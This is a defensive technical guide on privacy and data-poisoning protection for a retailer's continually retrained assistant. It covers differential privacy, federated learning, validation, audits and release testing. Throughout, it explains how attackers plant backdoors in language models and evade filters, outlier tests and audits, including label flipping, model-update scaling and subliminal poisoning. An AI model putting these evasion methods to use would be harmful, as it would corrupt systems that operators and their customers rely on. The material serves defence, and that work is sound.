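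Aggregation replaces individual records with totals. Microsoft's example is learning from combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The retailer might store only that 340 of 400 customers approved of an answer. Totals can still expose people when groups are small or somebody can compare the totals over time. If a public count of complaints about a medical device rises from 41 to 42 on the day a colleague complains, the new complaint is probably hers. The retailer could publish totals only for groups of at least 50 and update them less often, but an attacker who controls 49 members of a group of 50 could still work out the remaining member's data.

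Deduplication removes repeated text, which models memorise more easily, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found with their planted phrases. Operators can find exact copies by comparing short fingerprints of each text, and near-copies by measuring how many word sequences two texts share. Deduplication also weakens an attacker who repeats one message, but not one who rewrites it each time, and it cannot protect a customer whose unusual sentence appears only once. If the operator wants the training data to reflect that a question is common, it can keep a limited number of copies from different accounts.

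### What differential privacy guarantees

Filters remove things that look personal, so they fail when something personal looks ordinary. Differential privacy instead limits the effect of each person's data, whatever it contains. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

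The probabilities come from randomness in the training procedure. A small ε means that training would produce almost the same range of models with or without the person's data. The failure term δ allows a small exception, often much less than one in a million, and the examples below ignore it.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain customer's data was in the training set, which is odds of 1 to 1. By the formula, anything he sees when he examines the finished model is at most e^ε times as likely with that data as without it, so his odds can rise to at most e^ε to 1. That limit is 2.72 to 1 (73%) at ε = 1 and 2,981 to 1 (99.97%) at ε = 8.

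| ε | Highest level to which a 50% guess can rise | Most that one person can multiply the chance of any result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,981 |

These ceilings hold even if the attacker knows all the other records. A real attacker usually knows much less and does worse, so a model with ε = 8 may resist practical attacks well, but the formula doesn't guarantee this at that ε.

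The usual training method combines clipping, one of the caps on influence described earlier, with random noise. At each step:

1. The program computes a separate gradient for each person in the batch and shrinks any that is longer than C.
2. It adds the gradients together. Adding or removing one person now changes the total by at most C.
3. It adds random noise to every weight's entry in the total, with a standard deviation of σC.
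4. It divides by the number of people in the batch and updates the weights.

Clipping is necessary because noise can hide only a change of limited size. The noise is a problem for large models because it is added to every weight, so its total size grows with the number of weights. In a model with a billion weights and σ = 1, the noise in the summed gradient has a length of about 31,600C. Averaging over a batch of 1,000 people reduces this to about 32C, but the average gradient can be at most C long. With 300,000 people, the noise falls to about 0.1C. This is why private training needs very large batches and a lot of computing. The retailer has only 50,000 accounts a week, but it could freeze the main model and train a million added weights instead. With all the accounts in one batch, the noise would be about 0.02C.

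### Guarantees over a year of updates

A customer who uses the assistant every week contributes to 52 updates a year. If each update has ε = 0.5, simple addition gives a total of 26, which guarantees almost no privacy.

Simple addition gives the total for the worst case, in which every update reveals as much as possible in the same direction. Independent random noise makes this very unlikely because the errors partly cancel, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates. If the noise is normally distributed and each update has a δ of one in a million, more exact accounting gives an ε of about 4 for the year with the same δ. That could still raise a 50% guess to 98%. If the retailer used each customer's data in only one week out of four, the yearly ε would be about 2.

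The unit of protection matters as much as ε. Many training programs apply the guarantee to each example rather than each user. If a customer contributes four conversations to an update with ε = 0.5 per example, the customer's guarantee weakens to ε = 2. For someone who contributes 700, it weakens to ε = 350. To protect users, the program has to combine all of a user's examples into one gradient before clipping it. The guarantee then applies to each account, so ε doubles for someone with two accounts. It also does not fully protect a secret that many customers repeat, such as the private address of a seller they are all angry with.

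Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out a limit on how well differential privacy can protect against checkpoint comparison. To hide everything in an update, the guarantee would have to cover all the new data as a group, but then the data could not change the model enough to make it much better. The retaler can hide what one customer said while learning from thousands of others. But if thousands of customers complained about the same kettle, the retailer cannot teach the assistant about the complaints and also hide them.

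### Results from keyboards and language models

Google has used differential privacy in its phone keyboard, Gboard, which learns from live data. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe more than 20 language models that they trained this way and released to users. They limited how often each device could take part in training and started from models trained on public text. By then, every neural model that predicted the next word in Gboard had a formal differential privacy guarantee.

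They measured privacy on another scale, with values between 0.2 and 2. With a δ of one in ten billion, the standard conversion gives an ε of roughly 4.5 to 16. The guarantees cover everything a device contributes to a model, and Xu and colleagues report that the models remained highly useful. At the upper end, though, the formula alone offers little assurance. Predicting the next word on a phone is also much easier than answering questions about refunds.

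The loss of usefulness is clearer for general language models. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google said it was about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier, and found no detectable memorisation in its tests. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so if one person wrote ten sequences, the bound for that person would be 20. VaultGemma's smaller ε therefore does not mean that it protects people better than Gboard does.

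The retailer would probably lose much less accuracy by starting with a capable public model and applying differential privacy only to its customers' data than by training privately from scratch. The noise would still hide rare information first, so if only 20 customers mention a fault in a new product, the model may learn nothing about it.

### Why the same guarantee limits poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change which models training is likely to produce. This limit helps protect a customer's secret, and it also restricts the influence of a single attacker who submits a false claim.

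Suppose that, without an attack, an update has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the assistant a particular backdoor. With ε = 0.5 per account, one hostile account can raise this to at most about 1.6 in a million. The limit for a group uses ε multiplied by the number of accounts, so ten accounts can raise the chance by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148, to about 0.015%. With 28 accounts, the factor exceeds a million, which puts the limit above 100% and means it no longer restricts the attack.

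Accounts at the retailer are free, so an attacker could easily open 28. The attack might still fail with that many, because noise and clipping still work against it, but the operator would have to test this. The bound is also weak for behaviour that is already common. If the assistant has a 30% chance of learning to offer refunds too readily, a single account could in theory raise that chance to 49%. If the guarantee covers examples instead of accounts, an attacker needs only 28 conversations.

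### Training on users' devices

Federated learning keeps the raw data on users' devices. The operator sends the current model to many phones or computers, and each one trains it on local data and sends back only the change in the weights. A server averages these changes and updates the shared model. This suits Google's keyboard, because Google would otherwise have to collect what people type. It would help the retailer less, because the retailer runs its assistant on its own servers and has to receive customers' messages anyway.

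The changes can still reveal the data. With the running-centre detector, the server could calculate a device's data point from the change that device returned, just as an attacker can from two checkpoints. Changes to a language model reveal the data less exactly. Many language models have a separate row of weights for each token in their vocabulary, and one step of training on a short message changes mainly the rows for tokens in that message. Someone who sees the change can often tell which words the message contained, even without knowing their order.

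Secure aggregation hides individual changes from the server by adding random numbers that cancel out. Suppose two phones have to send 3 and 5, and share the secret number 17. The first sends 3 + 17 = 20, and the second sends 5 − 17 = −12. The server can recover only the total, 8. Real systems do this among many devices and can still compute a total when some disconnect. The total may still reveal something about a person whose data is unusual, so operators can combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, as Google did for two of the Gboard models.

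But hiding individual changes from the server also prevents it from inspecting them for poison. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues exploited this in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, a 2018 preprint. Their attacker controlled the training program on his device as well as the text, so he could train a model with a backdoor and multiply his change so that it would survive averaging. If the server averages 1,000 changes, for example, a change multiplied by 1,000 keeps its full effect. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them could make the backdoor work half the time. An attacker who could only poison the text needed to control 400 for the same result.

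*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) is much more reassuring. It found that federated learning was highly robust to poisoning under more realistic conditions, even with simple defences that need little computation, such as limiting the size of each change. It argued that many earlier experiments gave attackers an unrealistic share of the devices, often 20% or more, when 0.1% would already be a lot in a real product. In a network of 100 million phones, 0.1% is 100,000 phones.

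The two results conflict less than they seem to. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks meant to make the whole model less accurate, and such attacks have to overcome the influence of all the honest devices. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one narrow behaviour that few honest devices would contradict. Their eight participants were also only 0.01% of the total, well within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. An operator can reasonably worry less about a few phones making its keyboard model less accurate, but it should still test for backdoors.

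Limiting the size of each change would block the crude version of the attack, but only if the limit is enforced. If devices do their own clipping and secure aggregation hides the results, an altered device can skip the clipping. That also breaks the argument that differential privacy limits poisoning, because the argument assumes that every contribution is within the limit. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden change is short enough, but not that it isn't malicious, and they require extra computing. The operator also needs to check that devices are genuine, because running thousands of simulated phones may be cheaper than taking over real ones.

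### Limiting what the system returns

After training, the operator can still make it harder to extract data from the model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that returning only some of a model's predictions weakened their attack without making the model less useful. The NCSC gives operators separate principles on limiting access to a model, logging users' queries, and weighing security against the detail in its outputs, but these controls depend on one another.

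If the retailer uses a classifier to decide on refunds, it can show customers "approved" instead of "approved, 0.8731". The label contains much less information, but an attacker can partly recover the score by submitting many slightly altered versions of a request and seeing how much he has to change before the answer flips. Hiding the scores therefore mainly increases the number of queries he needs.

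A query limit makes those extra queries harder to send. Suppose an attacker wants to estimate, to within one percentage point, how often the assistant continues a sentence with a certain name. He needs one query if the interface returns token probabilities, but may need about 9,600 if it returns only text. With a limit of 100 queries a day, one account can send 700 before the next weekly update replaces the model, so he needs 14 accounts. At 20 a day he needs 69. The average customer has only four conversations a week, so even the lower limit would inconvenience very few people. A query limit will not stop an attacker who has many accounts or can accept a rougher estimate.

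The retailer should also stop customers from choosing between checkpoints, since comparing two versions reveals more than studying one. When it tests two versions on different customers, it can assign each account to one version and leave the version number out of the answers. An attacker with several accounts may still reach both, so the tests should be short. The retailer will want to keep some old checkpoints in case an update goes wrong, but each checkpoint should have a deletion date, and few people need access to them.

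## Validating incoming data before it is used for training

Data validation is the set of checks that incoming data must pass before an operator trains on it. Quick checks should run first so that slower ones have fewer records to process. In the examples below, an attacker aims to poison 250 of the online retailer's 200,000 weekly conversations, because about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

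### Source and format

The retailer should first confirm that each record came from its live service. When a conversation ends, the server can attach a provenance record listing the account's code, the time and the checkpoint that generated the answers, then sign both with a secret key. The training side can verify the signature but not create one. If an intruder edits a stored conversation or adds an invented one, the signature will be wrong or missing. The check won't catch an attacker who opens an account and chats, because those records are genuine. The retailer also has to protect the key and keep the link between examples and accounts, despite the privacy risk.

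The next step is to apply rules about format and range. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google does this in TFX, its platform for running machine learning systems. Hundreds of product teams used the validation tool to check several petabytes of data a day.

For each batch of data, the tool calculates statistics such as how often each field is present and which values it takes. It compares these with a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. A schema for the retailer might require every example to have exactly one rating, either "up" or "down". The tool drafts the first schema from existing data and engineers correct it. When a batch breaks a rule, the tool raises an alert and suggests a change to the schema that would make the batch valid. An engineer decides whether the data or the schema is wrong.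 If the app team has just added a "neutral" button, for instance, the schema needs to change.

The tool also generates artificial examples that fit the schema and runs the training code on them. This can reveal, for example, that the code takes the logarithm of a number the schema allows to be zero, before a real zero causes a crash. Another check compares training data with the data the live model receives. The team behind Google's app store used this check and found that some fields were always present in training but always missing from the live logs. Fixing this raised the rate at which people installed apps from the store's main page by 2%.

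These tools are designed to catch errors. A faulty app that leaves out the rating will probably do so thousands of times, and it won't change its output when the tool rejects its data. An attacker who uses the ordinary app automatically produces correctly formatted records.

Attackers who write the text themselves can adapt it to format rules with very little effort. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed bad data to the crawlers that collect web pages for training. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate mistakes. Of its code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public set of filters for training code, almost the same rate as real code (95.0%). The equivalent filters for ordinary text removed most of the output of another kind of tool, which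 traps crawlers in endless generated pages. But when the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, the share that passed rose from 16.4% to 91.9%.

### Limits on accounts

If the retailer trains on at most five conversations per account each week, the attacker needs 50 accounts instead of one. If it also accepts only one conversation per account on each subject, he needs 250 accounts for an attack that concerns a single product.

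A limit of five conversations a week per account means the retailer will ignore some feedback from busy customers. The average account supplies four, so the limit affects a minority, but these may be the customers with the most complicated problems. For accounts over the limit, the retailer should choose at random which five to keep, because an attacker would know when to send his conversations if it always kept the first five.

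An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, so the limit protects less when accounts cost little. To raise that cost, the retailer could train only on conversations from accounts that have received an order. If the cheapest order costs £5, 50 accounts would cost the attacker £250, minus any refunds. However, this would exclude conversations with people who ask questions before their first purchase.

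The next check is for accounts that act together. They may have been created within the same hour, paid for with the same card, or used to give the same rating to the same unusual answer. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) applies this idea to training on users' devices. Its defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose changes to the model resemble one another, since fake participants with a common goal tend to push the model in the same direction.

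Comparing accounts two at a time produces many false matches. The retailer's 50,000 accounts form about 1.25 billion pairs, so if two unrelated accounts look connected one time in a million, about 1,250 innocent pairs will match every week. Larger groups that match in several ways are better evidence, but innocent groups can match too, because students in one building share an internet address and customers copy complaint letters from the same forum. A patient attacker can avoid the check by opening a few accounts a week, using different cards, and having a language model reword each message.

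### Comparison with past data

A batch can satisfy every rule in the schema and still look very different from last week's. To measure this, Google's tool uses the largest change in the share of any one value:

d(p, q) = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of examples with value i in one batch, and qᵢ is its share in the other. If the share of conversations about deliveries falls from 50% to 47% and no other subject's share changes by more, the distance is 0.03. Zinkevich and colleagues prefer this measure to standard statistical tests because, with millions of examples, those tests flag differences too small to matter. Engineers can also easily understand the measure when choosing a threshold.

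The measure is much less useful against a narrow attack. Suppose a product normally comes up in 100 of the 200,000 conversations, and the attacker's 250 bring this to 350. The subject has grown 3.5-fold, but its share has risen by only 0.125 percentage points, so an alarm set at one percentage point would not go off. The retailer could measure relative growth instead, but small subjects often grow by chance. If 5,000 subjects each averaged four conversations a week, about five would reach 12 or more in a typical week without any attack.

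Engineers learn to ignore a tool that often raises false alarms. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that averaged 2.1 times the precision of earlier work in a case study at a large technology company. Precision is the share of alarms that are real problems, so if one alarm in five had been real before, about two in five would be real with the new method. This result also concerns corrupted data, not attackers.

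Attackers can also change how two features relate without changing how common either one is. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) calls this associative poisoning and demonstrates it on models that generate images. The same arithmetic works for support conversations. Suppose 1,000 conversations are split evenly between kettles and toasters, and for each product half end in a refund and half in a replacement. An attacker adds 100 conversations about kettles that end in a refund and 100 about toasters that end in a replacement. Kettles are still half of the conversations and refunds are still half of the outcomes, but 58% of kettle conversations now end in a refund.

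To catch this, the retailer would have to compare pairs of features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 500 false alarms a week. It makes more sense to check only the combinations where an error would do serious harm, such as product and refund.

### Second opinions on labels

A second person or a model can rate the same answer, and the retailer can discard ratings that the second opinion contradicts. This catches crude attacks in which an obviously wrong answer gets a thumbs-up, but honest raters also disagree with each other. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes noise in preference data to difficult judgements, a shortage of experts and consistent differences between raters. If the second opinion contradicts 20% of honest ratings and all 250 poisoned ones, it flags 40,200 conversations,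 of which only 0.6% are poisoned. The retailer would have to discard a fifth of its honest feedback to remove the attack.

Ratings that disagree with a language model judge might be the most informative ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users' feedback contains information that such a judge misses. For example, a customer might give a thumbs-down because her kettle doesn't have the suggested reset button, which the judge can't tell from the conversation. An operator can therefore use disagreement to choose which ratings people should review, but shouldn't discard data on that basis alone.

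*SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which flipping 0.3% of the preference labels was enough to manipulate a model and get past conventional defences. For the retailer, that is 600 ratings. Honest mistakes at that rate would be spread across all its subjects, but an attacker can concentrate all 600 on one. Many defences are designed for honest mistakes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes defence against deliberate manipulation of a fixed preference dataset as a gap in the literature, because earlier work mostly dealt with random noise or changing data.

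*SAFER* identifies the features inside the reward model that respond most strongly to each preference pair, which lets an operator locate the most influential labels. The paper uses the same method both to remove noise and to poison a small amount of data, so an attacker who can run it on a similar model could use it to decide which labels to flip.

Poison that gets past these checks may not fade with further training. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference data for a model that answers questions about images. On two of the tasks, the attack worked well by the second pass through the data and still worked after the fifth.

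### Outlier tests

Outlier tests remove examples that look unlike the rest, on the assumption that poison is unusual. One version measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this on poisoned training data that an attacker might offer to developers who want a better score on a benchmark. The filter flagged the most surprising inputs, up to a limit of 5% of the clean ones:

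| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poisoned examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval, the sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% |
| FalseReject, harmless requests that models often refuse | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% |

Removing 5% of the data at random would have caught more poisoned examples than the filter did, because the filter removed the least fluent text and the poisoned text was more fluent than the clean text. Removing unusually fluent text would have worked well on the second and third datasets, but an operator doesn't know in advance whether poisoned text will be more or less fluent than clean text. A filter that removed the examples the model fitted worst also found few of the poisoned ones.

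Attackers can make poisoned data look ordinary. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that common outlier filters stopped every existing attack tested, but that three new attacks designed with those filters in mind evaded tests based on an example's nearest neighbours, training loss and distance from the centre of its class.

The attacker may not even need to know which filter he faces. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied regression models, which predict a number such as a house price. Their attack gives each possible set of poisoned points a score:

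score = α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. They tested the attack on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances.

The defences included TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors and drops the rest. Against the stealthiest attack, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence, because they discarded genuine points far from the line and kept poisoned points close to it. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only while the poisoned share was below about 15%. However, a stealthy attacker needs more poisoned points, because each one does less damage.

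Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose an alternative, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction. It accepts points well within that uncertainty, flags those near its edge for inspection and rejects those far outside it. It did better than most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. At the retailer, 20% would be 40,000 conversations, which would take 8,000 accounts if each were limited to five. Account limits may therefore protect better against an attack on that scale than an improved outlier test would. An attack on one small subject could still reach 20% of the data on that subject.

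### Trial training

Instead of judging how an example looks, the operator can train on it and measure what happens. Nelson and colleagues' method for spam filters, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), works as follows:

1. Draw 20 emails at random for training and another 50 for testing.
2. Train a filter on the 20 and count its mistakes on the 50.
3. Add the new email to the 20, train again and count again.
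4. Repeat this with five different random draws and average the change.
5. Discard the new email if it made the filter much worse.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of their dictionary attack. Each attack message caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average. Ordinary spam messages each caused at most 4.4 more such errors on average, so any threshold between the two values separated the two groups perfectly. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested the method might be worth adopting against this less targeted kind of attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

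The gap is narrower than it sounds. Only 25 of the 50 test emails were legitimate, and training on one ordinary spam message could make the filter misjudge over a sixth of them. One message has that much influence only because the training set is so small. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary. It tested 120 clean messages, and if it had tested thousands, some would probably have crossed the threshold.

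RONI missed the attacks on one particular future email because the words in that email may not appear in any of the test emails. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) adds that in a targeted attack, each poisoned example may do too little harm to stand out. It describes a version of RONI that measures only the effect on the attacker's target, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender then has to know the target. The retailer could guess at likely targets and write test questions about refunds, bank details, account access and product safety, where a wrong answer would help an attacker most.

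Testing conversations one at a time would be impractical, even with the right questions. If 250 poisoned conversations together raise the chance of a wrong refund answer from 10% to 60%, each adds about 0.2 percentage points. To detect a change that small, the retailer would need about 180,000 test answers from each version of the model. If all 250 conversations are in the same trial, about 20 answers from each version would usually be enough.

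The retailer should therefore run trials on groups of conversations, such as all those about one product or all those from accounts opened in the same week. Testing 500 groups would take 500 training runs a week, perhaps on a smaller copy of the model. When a group makes the answers worse, the retailer can split it in half by account and test each half, to avoid rejecting all the honest conversations in the group. An attacker can make the poison harder to detect by spreading it over many groups, so that it has less effect in each trial.

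Trial training also penalises honest people whose data differs from the test set. The FoolsGold paper reports that RONI flagged honest participants as malicious because their data covered only part of what the test set covered. If the retailer's test questions are all in English, the retailer might reject useful Polish conversations because training on them slightly reduces the model's score.

RankGuard, the defence that tests incoming search models on a user's past clicks, gives each model a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. Gregoriadis and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked, and it outperformed the alternatives in most settings. However, they tested only attacks on overall ranking quality. Under their published formula, an incoming model that does exactly as well on the old searches gets a weight of one half, so a change that affected only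 searches the user had never made would still get that weight.

### Holding data back

Quarantine means waiting for some time before training on data that has passed the other checks. It helps only if other evidence of a problem arrives during the wait. For example, the fraud team may close some of the accounts that sent the data, a bank may report a stolen card, or customers may complain about the same wrong answer.

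Suppose the retailer has a 30% chance each week of discovering an attack from such evidence. Suppose also that 1% of correct answers change every week as prices, policies and products change, and that without quarantine the assistant is about a week behind on average.

| Time in quarantine | Chance of discovering the attack before training | Answers out of date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| 1 week | 30% | 2% |
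| 2 weeks | 51% | 3% |
| 4 weeks | 76% | 5% |
| 8 weeks | 94% | 9% |

Each extra week of delay adds less protection than the one before, but leaves the assistant another week out of date. The right delay depends on how quickly the retailer's own evidence arrives, which the retailer can estimate from past fraud cases.

It could hold conversations for different lengths of time, such as one week for customers with years of orders and four weeks for new accounts. An attacker can respond by opening accounts months ahead, but this slows him down and gives the fraud team longer to find the accounts. Urgent facts don't have to wait, since staff can add them to the pages the assistant looks up.

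### What a human audit can find

If reviewers read 1,000 of the week's 200,000 conversations at random, they have a 71% chance of reading at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. At three minutes per conversation, this takes 50 hours. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 2,400.

An audit catches a poisoned conversation only if the reviewer recognises it. Many poisoned conversations will look like an ordinary question with a plausible answer and a thumbs-up. If reviewers recognise 30% of the poisoned conversations they read, the chance that a random audit of 1,000 conversations uncovers the attack falls to 31%. The retailer can raise that chance by choosing which conversations to read. In the table below, the attacker uses 50 accounts with five conversations each.

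| What the reviewers read | Chance of reading a poisoned conversation | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations at random | 71% | 31% |
| Everything from 250 accounts at random, about 1,000 conversations | 22% | 19% |
| One conversation from each of 1,000 accounts, out of 2,000 new ones that include all 50 of the attacker's | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 conversations from a subject where 250 of 1,000 are poisoned | 99.7% | 79% |

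Reviewing whole accounts at random lowers the chance of finding any poisoned conversations, because they are clustered by account and reviewers will probably miss every cluster. It could still be worthwhile if reviewers can recognise five similar conversations side by side much more easily than the table assumes. Reviewing new accounts works far better, as long as the attacker's accounts are new.

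The last row shows that reviewers need to read only a few conversations once the retailer knows which subject to examine. But it has 500 subjects, and reading 20 conversations on each would mean reading 10,000. With time for 1,000, it can cover 50 subjects, so a random choice has a 10% chance of including the right one. The earlier checks can improve those odds even when they aren't reliable enough to reject data automatically. Reviewers could start with subjects that have grown suddenly, have many new accounts or did badly in trial training. They should also read some conversations at random, because otherwise they would never see an attack that avoids these signals.

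The retailer can estimate how often its reviewers recognize poisoned conversations by secretly adding known examples to their queue, as long as it removes them before training. Twenty examples would be too few for a precise estimate, because if reviewers found six of them, the true rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 54%.

### Poison that obeys every rule

Some poisoned data contains nothing a reviewer could object to. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament". They then had another model rate the rest three times for any favourable sentiment towards the UK, and deleted everything that scored above zero. The remaining data consisted of answers like "A software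 intermediary" to a question about what an API is. Models trained on this data still began to name the UK when asked about their favourite things.

The effect appeared in models from different companies, although its size varied. With Ronald Reagan as the subject, the share of test answers naming him rose from zero to 6% in one model and to 96% in another. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences based on the data alone, and none reliably stopped the attack. They told a model exactly how the attack worked and had it remove suspicious examples, had a model paraphrase every answer, and compared word frequencies with a clean version of the same dataset. They also trained a classifier on the poisoned data, which identified which of five datasets an example came from about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

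Filters that judge examples individually can miss a pattern that a model learns from the whole dataset. Suppose a harmless phrase appears in 50% of clean answers and 52% of poisoned ones. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from a single answer about where it came from. Over 10,000 answers, though, the difference is roughly four times as large as chance variation would normally produce, and training adjusts the model to the whole set. An operator could look for the difference across the dataset, but would have to know which of countless harmless patterns to measure.

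The retailer's customers would struggle to carry out this attack. Most of the test datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike the backdoors that needed about 250 documents. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. The attacker's 250 conversations are only 0.125% of the retailer's data, and the assistant writes the answers in them. A contractor who supplies thousands of example answers could carry out the attack much more easily. For such data, the retailer should rely less on reading the examples and more on provenance: which model or person wrote them, under what instructions, and how much of the training set comes from that source. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the whole dataset and of the trained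 model.

### Real changes that look like attacks

Suppose one of the retailer's kettles starts to overheat and a newspaper reports it. Within a day, the assistant has 3,000 conversations about the kettle, up from the usual 100 a week. Many come from new accounts, because people who bought the kettle as guests now register to claim a refund. Hundreds contain the same complaint, pasted from a consumer website. Customers give a thumbs-down to the answer "This model is safe to leave plugged in", which earlier customers had approved.

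Almost every check in this section would raise an alarm. The amount of data on the subject has grown 30-fold, the accounts look coordinated, the text is duplicated and the ratings contradict past ones. Trial training would lower the model's score on the retailer's old test questions, because those still list the dangerous answer as correct. If the retailer rejected the data automatically, its assistant would keep telling people that the kettle was safe.

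A competitor could produce the same pattern to drive customers away from a good kettle. The conversations alone may not distinguish the two cases, so the retailer needs evidence that is harder to fake. It can check how many of the complaining accounts bought the kettle before the story appeared, because two years of purchases by 2,000 people are very difficult to arrange after the fact. It can also check whether warehouse staff have found burnt kettles among the returns, and ask the manufacturer.

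While staff investigate, the retailer can have the assistant stop calling the kettle safe and send customers who ask about it to a human agent. This limits the harm whether or not the fault is real, and it doesn't require training on the disputed data. If the fault is real, staff should correct the test questions before repeating the trial training. They should still apply account limits to the conversations they release, because an attacker could hide malicious conversations in the surge.

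Published tests give little evidence of how well poisoning defences handle this. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split their data at random to remove any change over time. They explain that splitting it by date would have made it hard to tell whether errors came from the attack or from natural changes in the data. A random split makes sense for an experiment, but an operator faces attacks and natural changes at the same time. The NCSC advises designers to plan for a jump in the error rate, whether from an attack, unfamiliar inputs or drift, and warns them not to rely on the model to detect it.

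### What rejections reveal

An attacker can learn a filter's rules by testing them. Suppose the retailer's limit were between 1 and 1,000 conversations per account, and the app displayed "Thanks, but we can't use this feedback" whenever an account exceeded it. The attacker could try 500 conversations from one account, then 250 or 750 from another depending on the result, and find the exact limit in ten attempts.

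If the app thanks everyone in the same way, the attacker has to work out from the next checkpoint's behaviour whether his data got through. Each attempt takes at least a week, and the result is unreliable because an attack can fail for other reasons. The retailer can also vary the limit at random, for example between three and seven, so what he learns one week may be wrong the next. But honest customers whose ratings the retailer wrongly discards never find out either, so they can't complain. The retailer could say publicly that it filters feedback, but keep the thresholds secret, and have reviewers regularly check a sample of rejected conversations for mistakes.

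Keeping a filter's thresholds secret helps more than keeping its method secret, because an attacker can download the same open-source filters and privately test his data against them as often as he likes. The stealthy regression attack succeeded without any knowledge of the defence by keeping poisoned points close to the clean ones. Account limits remain more effective than content filters when the attacker knows about them. If each account can contribute only five examples, he still needs 50 accounts to contribute 250.

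## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an updated model

Some poisoned data will get past the checks on incoming data, so the operator also has to test what the model learned from it. The NCSC tells operators to check an updated model as if it were a new one (2022 guidance, principles 4.1 and 4.2). The previous version's test results may not hold for the retrained model, which may have lost some abilities and may give quite different answers, particularly on inputs the previous version could only just handle.

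The two principles name these controls:

- Release conditions: an automatic process puts a checkpoint into service only if it meets set performance targets.
- Filters at several points in data collection, with people regularly reviewing both the filters and the data they remove.
- Metadata that records every change to the model and its dataset.
- Alerts that ask a person to investigate when a measurement moves too far from the original model or the previous update.
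- Human testing, possibly at every release.
- Running several models in parallel, or giving the update to a small group of users.
- Rollback, in case the operator has collected poisoned or mislabelled data.

The NCSC lets operators test less when an update affects only one device's copy of the model. It sets no thresholds, so each operator has to choose its own.

### Why average scores miss narrow poisoning

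Suppose the online retailer's trusted reference set contains 5,000 questions with correct answers, ten on each of 500 subjects. The assistant answers 90% of the questions correctly. An attacker then poisons an update so that every answer about one kettle is wrong. The assistant loses nine correct answers, and its overall score falls from 90% to 89.82%.

Updates without poisoned data also change answers. If an update makes 2% of the answers wrong and corrects another 2%, 200 answers change. When each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the number of correct answers typically moves by about 14, so a loss of nine would not stand out. The retailer would notice the loss if it scored each subject separately, because the score on the ten kettle questions falls from nine to zero.

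It still has to choose how large a loss should raise an alarm. If legitimate changes fall at random, about eight of the 500 subjects will lose two or more correct answers in a normal update. Losses of three or more will occur only about once every two updates across all 500, so three is a more practical threshold. Real changes are less random because, for example, a new returns policy alters many answers at once.

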